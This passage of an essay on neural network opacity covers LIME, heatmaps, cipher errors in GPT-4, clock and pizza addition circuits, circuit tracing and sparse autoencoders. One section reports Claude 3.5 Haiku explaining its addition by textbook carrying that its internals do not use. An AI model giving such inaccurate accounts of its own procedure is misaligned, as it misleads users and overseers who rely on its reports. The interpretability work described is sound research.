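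A heatmap helps identify *f′* only if a person recognises something in it. In Zednik's example of a network that classifies handwritten digits, the highlighted pixels look like a 2, and he concludes that the network outputs "2" because the image depicts a 2. The map alone supports only the weaker conclusion that these pixels contributed to the output. A network that had learned to detect ink in certain fixed positions could produce much the same map but misclassify a 2 written in the corner of the page.

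Zednik expects that a heatmap in the tank story would have highlighted the clouds. That would have been a useful warning, but the viewer would still have had to work out whether the network was responding to the clouds' shape, their colour or the dim light. Zednik also points out that networks often detect complicated features that people have no name for and cannot recognise in a highlighted region.

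### LIME

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), published by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin in 2016, does not need access to the network's weights. To explain why a network diagnosed a patient with flu, LIME makes many copies of the patient's record, each with some details changed or removed, and runs the network on them. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the real record more heavily, and reports the few details with the most influence in that model. In an example Creel takes from Ribeiro and his co-authors, the explanation is sneezing, a headache and no fatigue.

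The linear model is reliable only near the case it was fitted to. For example, the line 6*x* − 9 closely approximates the curve *x*² near *x* = 3. At *x* = 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the curve gives 9.61, but at *x* = 10 the line gives 51 and the curve gives 100. A doctor could make the same sort of error by treating the explanation of one patient's diagnosis as a general rule for diagnosing flu.

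A short list of factors can also hide how they combine. Suppose one network reports flu only when a patient has both a headache and a fever, and another reports it when a patient has either. The networks disagree about every patient who has just one of the symptoms. For a patient with both, LIME could test four versions of the record: both symptoms, only the headache, only the fever, and neither. If the four count equally, the best-fitting linear model gives each symptom a weight of 0.5 for both networks, and only the constant term differs. Counting the closer copies more heavily would change the weights, but the doctor would still see the same two symptoms weighted equally in each explanation.

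LIME can still expose a strange *f′*, because a person can usually recognise its factors. Creel imagines a doctor wondering why toe injuries are an important symptom in predicting myopia. Even without knowing how the network works, the doctor could suspect that it had learned a correlation peculiar to those records.

Creel classifies LIME as a source of functional transparency, her term for knowledge of the algorithm, and thinks it shows which parts of the algorithm the network used for one decision. Zednik thinks it helps answer questions about what a system does and why. Zednik has the better case, because LIME gets all its information from inputs and outputs. It will therefore explain two networks that compute the same *f* in the same way, apart from chance differences between the altered copies of the input. It could not distinguish networks that add on a clock face by different procedures,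 like those that Zhong and colleagues found, as long as their answers matched.

Creel accepts that the original network never builds a linear model and does not decide in the way LIME's list suggests. Her classification is understandable, because a rule that merely matches the outputs near one case can look like one the system follows.

LRP is harder to assign to one level. It uses the weights, so it can produce different heatmaps for two networks that compute the same *f*. A difference between heatmaps may reflect the networks' procedures rather than their functions.

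### The dumbbell with an arm attached

LRP and LIME start from a real input, but the Google researchers who found arms in their network's images of dumbbells started from the label and built an input to fit it. As Creel describes the method, they gave the network an image of random noise, made two random changes to it, and kept whichever version the network rated closer to "dumbbell". After many repetitions, the noise had turned into fragments of dumbbells, with forearms and biceps lifting them.

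These images are evidence that *f* gives a higher score for "dumbbell" when arms are present. They do not show that the network would fail on a dumbbell lying on the floor. Testing that would require a photograph of one. If the researchers' suspicion about the training photographs was right, *f* was tracking a link between dumbbells and arms in those photographs, and the network could reduce its errors by responding to both. Creel says engineers usually deal with such a problem by retraining the network, in this case perhaps with photographs of dumbbells that nobody is holding.

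Creel classifies the case as run transparency, but the researchers had learned both that the network responds to arms and why it came to do so. The first finding is about the network's function, and they could have discovered it without knowing anything about the training photographs, while the second is about training.

Creel also questions whether the arms were a mistake. People make dumbbells to lift them, so the concept of a dumbbell might include an arm. Whether a network tracks the wrong regularity depends on what its users wanted it to track, which no one can determine by examining the network.

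### Predicting a language model's errors from its training

A large language model will attempt almost any task that someone can put into words, so nobody can test more than a tiny part of its function. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the most informative tests by considering the problem the models were trained to solve, which was autoregression, or predicting the next word, mostly in text from the internet. They compare the effects of this training to human back pain, which some biologists trace to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

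By Bayes' rule, a model that outputs the most probable text given an input is in effect choosing the output that maximises *P(input | output) × P(output)*. The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text, regardless of the input. In decoding a cipher, only one message fits, so the first factor should be zero for every other message and the second should make no difference. But a network's estimates are imperfect, so wrong messages keep some probability, and a common wrong message can score higher than the correct one.

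GPT-4 made an error of this kind with a cipher called rot-13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. In the correct message, people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". This could happen if, in the model's estimate, the coded letters favoured "chanted" by 20 to 1 but "changed" was 100 times as common in such a sentence. "Changed" would then be five times as likely as "chanted" overall.

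The errors follow from the training objective together with the premise that the network falls short of it, especially on tasks that were rare in its training. The argument needs this premise because a perfect next-word predictor would decode the cipher correctly, as the correct message is what comes next.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better on common tasks and when the right answer is probable text, and that the probability of the input would matter less. They tested five models on eleven kinds of task. The table gives some results for GPT-4, including two comparisons, on ciphers and counting, that *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* reports from the same research.

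| Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | 97% (answer is a likely sentence) | 53% (answer is an unlikely one) |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% (likely answer) | 2% (unlikely answer) |
| Decoding a simple cipher | 51% (likely answer) | 13% (unlikely answer) |
| Counting letters in a list | 97% (answer is 30) | 17% (answer is 29) |
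| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% (most common variant) | 23% (a rare variant) |

A person who can decode a shift cipher with one shift can decode it with any other, by moving each letter back the right number of places. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages correctly with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large collection of internet text, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. Given one message with a shift of 10, it produced Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

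The probability of the answer had a significant effect in nearly every combination of model and task. The exceptions were Gemini 1.0, which scored zero on ciphers throughout, and Claude 3, which showed no clear effect on acronyms. As predicted, the probability of the input usually mattered little, but it mattered a great deal when models had to give public figures' birthdays, which they could only have learned in training.

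These experiments reduce functional opacity but do not remove it. When asked to decode a message, GPT-4 often did so correctly if the shift and the message were common, but its output drifted towards familiar text if they were not. Testing it only on ordinary sentences in rot-13 would have given a poor idea of what it did with other shifts and messages. The researchers predicted the direction of the errors from how the model was trained, but they had to run the experiments to learn how large the errors were.

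### Whether newer models still show the effect

Later in 2024, the same researchers repeated part of the work with o1-preview, a model OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. They found that it did much better on many of the tasks but was still sensitive to probability (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

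The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had almost vanished, partly because o1-preview made so few errors. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with *i*, it sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more text in its hidden reasoning to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it got almost all of both right. A rare task can therefore be harder for a model even when the model makes no more mistakes on it.

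The same difficulty affects tests of more recent models. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of it. Two Claude models made no mistakes either way. The experiment did not compare common answers with rare ones, and with so few errors a difference would have been hard to detect. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way of generating better instructions for language models and finds that it helps more with rare cipher shifts than with common ones. This suggests that the models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, still had more room to improve on rare shifts.

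Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, found a related weakness in counting. They gave four models lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis, and asked how many items each list contained. The kind of item should make no difference, but OpenAI's o3 was 41 percentage points more accurate on the easiest kind than on the hardest. The gap was 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. For o3 and Claude, stating explicitly what separated the items did little to close the gap, as did marking each item with tags.

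More than half of each model's wrong answers were multiples of ten. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 counted to 30 far better than to 29, but it is weaker evidence because anyone who estimates a total is likely to round it, and Ríos-García and colleagues did not compare accuracy on round and non-round totals.

They conclude that language models "do not implement algorithms" but approximate them. Their results support a conclusion about the function these models compute when asked to count, which is not exactly counting because it depends on what the items are. The results do not show that the models lack an algorithm. A network could follow a definite procedure that gives the right total for some kinds of item and the wrong one for others. Finding that procedure would require evidence about what the network does between receiving the list and giving the answer.

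## Algorithmic opacity, or not knowing the procedure a network follows

Even when a network's count depends on what the items are, the network follows some procedure to get from the list to a total. Someone can know every total it gives without knowing that procedure. On Zednik's account, knowing the procedure means knowing the intermediate states between input and output, and the transitions from each state to the next.

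Someone can write down a network's forward pass without knowing what procedure the network follows. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* calls this a trivial application of Marr's algorithmic level. Without some interpretation of the network, the forward pass is a very long list of multiplications, without showing what any of the numbers stand for. It is also a poor guide to changing the network. Zednik points out that engineers often cannot predict whether altering a single weight will transform the network's behaviour or make no noticeable difference.

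Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". The translation has to be short enough for a person to follow and true of the network. Researchers usually check whether it is true by changing an intermediate state and seeing whether the output changes as the translation predicts.

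### Two ways to add on a clock face

Addition on a clock face is the best-studied case. On a 12-hour clock each hour covers 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues found this "clock" procedure.

A network cannot store an angle directly, so it stores a point on a circle, given by the angle's cosine and sine. The number 9 becomes (0, −1) and 5 becomes (−0.87, 0.5). To add the angles, the network uses two rules from school trigonometry:

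- cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
- sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The first gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gives 0.87 + 0 = 0.87, so the result is the point (0.5, 0.87), at 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by how close its angle is to 60 degrees and outputs the answer with the highest score. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

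A full list of the multiplications for this sum would include −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. Anyone could check that line, but they would need to know the procedure to see that −1 and 0.5 are the sines of two angles and that their product helps to add those angles.

Zhong and colleagues discovered an alternative, which they called the "pizza" procedure. It starts with the same two points but averages them. The midpoint between 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210 degrees, halfway between 150 and 270. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2.

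The doubling is needed because pairs with the same total can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 30 degrees and that of 9 and 5 is at 210, but both angles double to 60. All the midpoints for a total of 2 lie on one line through the centre, and the region closest to that line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name. A network that follows this procedure has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint. In trained networks, the units turn the midpoint into a point at the doubled angle, without explicitly computing the angle, and the network compares that point with the possible answers.

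Adding angles requires multiplying a number from one input by a number from the other, while the pizza procedure needs only absolute values. Units that replace negative numbers with zero can easily produce these. If one unit receives *x* and another receives −*x*, their activations add up to |*x*|.

Zhong and colleagues trained two networks to add on a circle of 59 numbers. The first, a small transformer (the design behind most language models), learned the clock procedure. Its attention layers move information between positions in the input and multiply some activations by amounts computed from others. In the second network, the researchers fixed those amounts in advance, which removed the easy way to multiply, and the network learned the pizza procedure.

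### Telling the two procedures apart

Both networks learned to add, so the answers they choose don't reveal which procedure they follow. The scores behind the answers do. If *a* and *b* are the inputs, *c* is a possible answer and *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

For the right answer, *c* equals *a* + *b* and the shared part of the formulas is 1. The clock score is then the same for every pair, while the pizza score depends on the difference between the inputs. On a 12-hour clock, the scores for four sums that all come to 2 are:

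| Sum | Difference | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows the weakness of the pizza procedure. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3, which add up to 0, is also the centre, so the procedure cannot distinguish the two sums.

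Zhong and colleagues measured how much the scores for right answers varied among pairs of inputs with the same difference, compared with how much they varied overall. A value near 0 means that the difference accounts for almost all the variation. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary transformer. The researchers also measured how a score would respond to a slight change in each input's representation. Averaging treats both inputs alike, so the responses should match. They were 99% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33% similar in the ordinary transformer.

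These scores are themselves outputs, so strictly speaking the networks compute different functions, unless only the chosen answer counts as the output. A pattern in the scores also cannot prove that a network follows a particular procedure, since a third procedure might produce the same pattern. The case for the pizza procedure is stronger because Zhong and colleagues also changed the networks' internals.

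Each network arranged its numbers on several circles, in a different order on each. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula accounted for about 75%.

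The extra circles correct errors. With one circle the pizza network got 33% of sums right, and with three it got 91%, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. With only one circle left, the clock network's scores varied with the total, which neither the clock formula nor the pizza formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the network performs the last step, choosing the answer, imperfectly. Even for a network this small, the formula only approximates what the network does.

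### One abstract algorithm behind both

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that clock and pizza, two apparently competing accounts of how networks add, are versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem.

The theorem makes it possible to replace a sum on a large circle with sums on smaller ones. Twelve is 3 × 4, so a person can add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock using only remainders. Dividing 9 and 5 by 3 leaves remainders of 0 and 2, so the answer must leave a remainder of 2 and could be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing them by 4 leaves 1 and 1, so the answer must again leave 2 and could be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2, the only number on both lists.

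This cannot work exactly for 59, because 59 is prime and has no smaller circles inside it, so networks use looser groups. On one of the circles that Zhong and colleagues isolated, neighbouring numbers differ by 7, so the numbers closest to 0 are 7 and 52, followed by 14 and 45. On another circle, neighbours differ by 20, so the closest to 0 are 20 and 39, followed by 40 and 19. If the right answer is 0, units tuned to it on the first circle also give some support to the first four numbers, and units tuned to it on the second give some to the other four. Only 0 gets strong support from both. The paper calls these groups approximate cosets, and the method an approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

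The theory predicts that if a network's circles are chosen at random, the number needed to separate the right answer from all the wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. For an even chance that the right answer beats every other by at least a tenth of its own score, the paper's formula gives four circles for 59 numbers and six for 590. When the researchers trained clock networks, pizza networks and simpler layered networks on circles of many sizes, the number of circles the networks learned grew at about this rate.

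The researchers also replaced the units' activity with simple waves fitted to it, in networks of one to four layers. The networks still added correctly in most of the settings tested. Transformers with more than one layer needed a second kind of wave in their later layers. When the size of the circle had factors, as 66 does, all the designs favoured circles that matched those factors, as one would expect from a method like the theorem. Simple networks without an adjustable representation of the inputs learn about half as many circles as there are numbers. Adding such a representation, or another layer, reduces this to a handful, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

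The paper compares clock and pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the two procedures also differ in ways that matter for some purposes. A person can therefore know a network's procedure in outline without knowing its details. Someone who knows only the abstract method can estimate how many circles a network will use. But they need to know whether a network multiplies or averages to predict that one will be less confident about 10 + 4 than about 1 + 1 and that another will be equally confident about both.

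### Decoding intermediate values

Researchers found the clock and pizza procedures in tiny networks whose circles they could plot. An older method tests a guess about the procedure when plots show nothing obvious. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained networks to work out sums with nested brackets. These were recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry what they have computed so far in a small set of activations, in this case 15.

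Two strategies can evaluate (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) from left to right. A *recursive* strategy works out each bracket separately, storing earlier results until they are needed. A *cumulative* strategy keeps one running total and tracks whether the brackets around the next number turn a plus into a minus.

| Number just read | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
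| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 7 | −1 + 7 = 6 | 6 − 7 = −1 |

Both strategies end with −1, since 5 − 6 is also −1. But after the 3, a network following one strategy would hold −1, while a network following the other would hold 6.

To find out which strategy the network followed, Hupkes and colleagues trained a second, much simpler model, called a diagnostic classifier, to predict each strategy's values from the network's 15 activations. On 5,000 expressions containing nine numbers, more than any in training, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. It also predicted whether the network was due to add or subtract, with 93% accuracy on expressions of that length.

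The two strategies often hold the same value, so the lower figure is not evidence that the network was partly recursive. In ((2 + 3) − 4), for example, both hold 5 after the 3. The network did not fully match the cumulative strategy either. The classifiers did well when the nested brackets came at the start of an expression and badly when they came at the end, although the cumulative strategy has less to remember in the second case. The decoded values also changed gradually where the strategy's values jump. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network "roughly approximates" the cumulative strategy, which is about as much as their evidence supports.

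It may support less, because a classifier that can decode a value does not show that the network uses it. If the first layer of a loan program copied the applicant's postcode and every later weight on that copy were zero, a classifier could read the postcode perfectly, but changing the copy would never change a score. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* also notes that a powerful enough classifier can learn the answers whatever the network represents, which is why Hupkes and colleagues used a simple linear one. However, a linear classifier can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, so its poor fit to the recursive values doesn't quite rule them out.

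Zednik objects that it isn't clear how anyone could use a diagnostic classifier to change what a network does. The problem remains, although the technique is now less popular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the work of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of the information present in networks. They warn that researchers still need to be careful about what they infer from that information's presence.

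### Switching units off

The experiment that removed trees from generated pictures of churches avoids this difficulty. Bau and colleagues, whose 2018 study Zednik describes, worked with generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images. They looked for units that were active where a picture contained trees. Switching those units off removed the trees and left the rest of the picture convincing, while switching them on added trees. They found units responsible for unwanted textures in the same way and removed the textures.

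According to Zednik, a group of units counts as a detector of a feature when the units respond reliably to that feature, no other units respond to it in the same way, and the group makes a significant difference to the output. A diagnostic classifier can provide evidence that the units respond reliably, but only an intervention can establish that they make a significant difference to the output.

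The method works only if a few units perform most of the computation. When a network spreads a value over a whole layer, as the recurrent network may have done with its running total, there is no small group of units to switch off. Finding a tree detector also identifies only one state in the network's procedure.

### Tracing a path through a language model

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to recover the transitions in a network's procedure as well as the states. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a substitute for part of the model. The substitute has 30 million components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something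 a person can recognise, such as Texas.

For each prompt, the researchers corrected the substitute model so that it matched the original, then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output. They mapped these influences in a diagram called an attribution graph, discarding weak connections and grouping similar features by hand. Because the graph describes the substitute model, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or boosting features in the original.

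In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin. If the model uses the Texas step, replacing it should change the answer. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

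In another test, the model read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of the pregnancy disorder preeclampsia. Features for preeclampsia were active, although the prompt never mentioned it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses this case to argue that a list of active features is not enough to tell which route a model takes, because one also has to know which features activate which. The model might have gone straight from the symptoms to a related symptom, with the diagnosis active but unused, like the copied postcode. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its other symptoms became inactive and the model's first suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct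 problem instead. The diagnosis therefore had some effect on the model's original suggestion.

### How language models add

By the school method, adding 36 and 59 means carrying a 1 from the last digits. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does something else. It follows two main paths at the same time:

1. On the approximate path, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
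2. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The approximate path puts the total near 92, and the second path, which works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, gives the last digit, 5. The network needs both to reach 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. It does no carrying, since the approximate path already puts the total in the nineties.

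The model uses the same table even when the task isn't presented as addition. In a list of academic references, it had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for 6 plus 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit in more than one kind of question.

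Kantamneni and Tegmark reached similar conclusions from a different starting point in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), which began with how models represent numbers. They found a part of the representation that tracks a number's size, and parts that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, like positions on circles. Keeping only these parts preserved much of the models' ability to add. The circle that repeats every 10 is a clock for last digits, with 36 degrees per digit. On this clock, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. A table of last digits and a ten-hour clock give the same results, so the two accounts may describe one process. They still differ, because only a table could contain a single wrong entry.

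Nikankin and colleagues described the procedure as a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a rough rule, such as favouring answers in a certain range or with a certain last digit, and the right answer collects the most support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) confirmed part of this in another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One of the model's neurons tracked the last digit of the total, another tracked the tens digit, and both contributed to the answer. These results come from different models and methods, so the separate handling of digits is unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's substitute.

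If many rules contribute to an answer, removing one should often leave the answer unchanged. In *ADAG* (2026), which presents a way to describe attribution graphs automatically, the most probable answer to one addition prompt was 42. It remained the most probable, at 81%, when the researchers switched off a group of components labelled "correct addition sums", and at 70% when they switched off "correct large addition". A bag of heuristics would behave this way, but the same result would occur if the labels were wrong and the groups had little to do with adding.

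### What the model reports about its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The attribution graph for this version of the question contained the same features as before, with the approximate path and the table of last digits, but nothing that corresponded to carrying.

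The reply was partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get a last digit of 5. But carrying belongs to the textbook method, and Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation came from there. Training on text written by people taught the model how people explain addition. The procedure it uses came from weight updates that made its answers more accurate, and nothing in training required the explanation to match that procedure.

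A user who asks a model for its method may therefore receive a correct way to solve the problem that is not the way the model solved it. Checking the explanation's arithmetic would not reveal this, because the arithmetic is right. The case does not show that models' explanations are always unreliable, because here the model gave its answer in a single word before anyone asked for an explanation. A model that writes out the carrying first, and then takes the result from its own text, might depend on those steps.

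### How far circuit tracing reaches

Lindsey and colleagues reported in March 2025 that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This rough estimate depends on what they found satisfying and which prompts they chose. Their published cases come from the successful quarter, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

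When the method finds nothing, the reason is often unclear. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes had features active for the word that would end the line, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the substitute may have lacked a feature for the planned word. For the same reason, they warn that failing to find dangerous reasoning in a model would be only weak evidence that there was none.

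The graphs also leave out part of the procedure by design. They reuse the original model's attention patterns unchanged, so they can show what happened to information after it moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it.

Other researchers have since made the method easier to use. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) is a public software library for finding these graphs and testing them by intervention, and its developers have tried it on models with up to 14 billion weights. Somebody must then interpret the graphs. Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

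Interpreting features by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested one such system on about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers, a task for which earlier work had already established what a good description should contain. The system sorted the features into groups with names such as "plus sign" and "year digits". Almost none of the names referred to a step in the arithmetic, such as carrying, estimating the size of the total or looking up a last digit. Even so, the groups scored well on standard automatic measures of interpretability, which did not distinguish names that help explain how the model adds from names that only describe their features accurately. The researchers think that better feature descriptions and a better grouping method might still recover the procedure.

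## Implementation opacity, or not knowing what carries the procedure out

Someone who knows a network's procedure may still not know what carries it out, either in the network or in the machine that runs it. The procedure's *network implementation* is the weights and activations that realize it. Not knowing these is close to lacking structural transparency in Creel's sense. The procedure's *physical implementation* is the machine that does the arithmetic, along with the circumstances of a particular run. Zednik's where-questions and Creel's run transparency concern the physical implementation.

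Writers easily slide from discussing a machine's physical parts to discussing the parts of a network. He et al. explain implementation with the mechanical parts and silicon circuits of calculating devices. When they turn to deception in AI systems, they ask which "physical circuits" carry it out, and then ask about layers, units and attention heads. An ordinary chip uses the same circuits to calculate many units, so a unit isn't a physical part of the chip. Someone could therefore know everything about a unit's role in the network without being able to locate it in the machine.

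### Units that respond to unrelated things

It would be easy to find which parts of a network carry out a procedure if each unit represented one thing. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that some neurons in the models its researchers had studied correspond cleanly to one feature, meaning one property of the input. Many others are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names. A network can also spread one feature over many units, called a distributed representation. A list of what each unit responds to is therefore not enough to find where the network represents dates.

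Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. A network in superposition represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature a pattern of activations and letting the patterns overlap. For example, two units could represent three features like this:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| City | 1 | 0 |
| Date | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

These two units can have negative activations. To measure how strongly a feature is present, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adds the products. If a text contains only a date, the activations are −0.5 and 0.87. The score for "date" is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the scores for "city" and "code" are both −0.5. Replacing negative scores with zero correctly leaves only the date.

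The method gives wrong scores when features occur together. A text with both a city and a date produces activations of 0.5 and 0.87, so each of those features scores 0.5, half the correct value. If all three features are present, their patterns cancel and both activations are zero, just as they would be if the text contained none of them. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, in networks that can tolerate some error.

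*Toy Models of Superposition* describes a small network trained to represent five features with two numbers. When the features occurred often, the network represented only the two most important. When they were rare, it represented more of them, and their representations overlapped.

Patterns can overlap much less in large networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a known lower limit on the largest overlap. If *n* patterns of length 1 share *m* units, at least one pair must overlap by √((*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1))) or more. For three patterns and two units, this is √(1/4) = 0.5, which is the overlap in the table, ignoring its sign. For a million patterns and 4,096 units, the limit is only about 0.016, although a real network may not reach it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that in toy networks, the number of units needed to represent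 every feature grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once.

According to Barez and colleagues, superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of openly available models. Superposition is easiest to argue for with tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, because they can be counted. A model may have to represent more than 50,000 tokens with at most a few thousand units per layer, so the tokens have to share units. Nobody has a similar list of a model's concepts, so it is harder to establish that the concepts also outnumber the units.

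### Reordering the units

Even a complete list of weights describes a network in only one of many equivalent ways. Suppose one unit has an activation of 4 and an outgoing weight of 2, and another has an activation of 6 and an outgoing weight of 1. Together they contribute 8 + 6 = 14 to the output. If the units swap places and keep all their connections, the total is still 14. A layer of ten units can be arranged in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders, and two such layers in more than 13 trillion, without changing the function the network computes.

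Units that replace negative numbers with zero allow a further change, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) mention in a footnote to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Doubling everything that enters such a unit and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the output. The unit with an activation of 4 would then have an activation of 8 and an outgoing weight of 1, and would still contribute 8.

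Two networks can have very different lists of weights but follow the same procedure if they differ only in the order of the units within their layers. Not knowing why a unit is seventh in its layer rather than third is harmless, because there is nothing to explain. But an engineer comparing the two lists could easily miss that they describe the same network unless they matched up the units first.

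### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap across units, researchers need a way to separate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the activations of a larger one. Circuit tracing uses a related method to build its substitute model. The procedure is:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations **x** of one layer.
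2. Turn each set of activations into a longer list of features, **f** = σ(*W*ₑ**x** + **b**ₑ). The rule σ sets most of them to zero.
3. Rebuild the activations from the few features that remain, **x̂** = *W*_d **f** + **b**_d.
4. Adjust the weights *W* and constants **b** to reduce the loss, *L* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ*S*(**f**).
5. Look at the texts that activate each feature, and describe what they have in common.

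The first part of the loss measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The second part, *S*, penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest features.

Each feature comes with a direction, a list of numbers that gives each unit's share in the feature's pattern. In the two-unit example, a successful autoencoder would find three directions, one for each row of the table. It would show that both units carry "date", in the proportions −0.5 and 0.87.

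### Why the features are not unique

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find the true list of a network's features. Two studies from early 2025 make this unlikely.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the features are complete and whether they are atomic (impossible to split further). It illustrates the difficulty with three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

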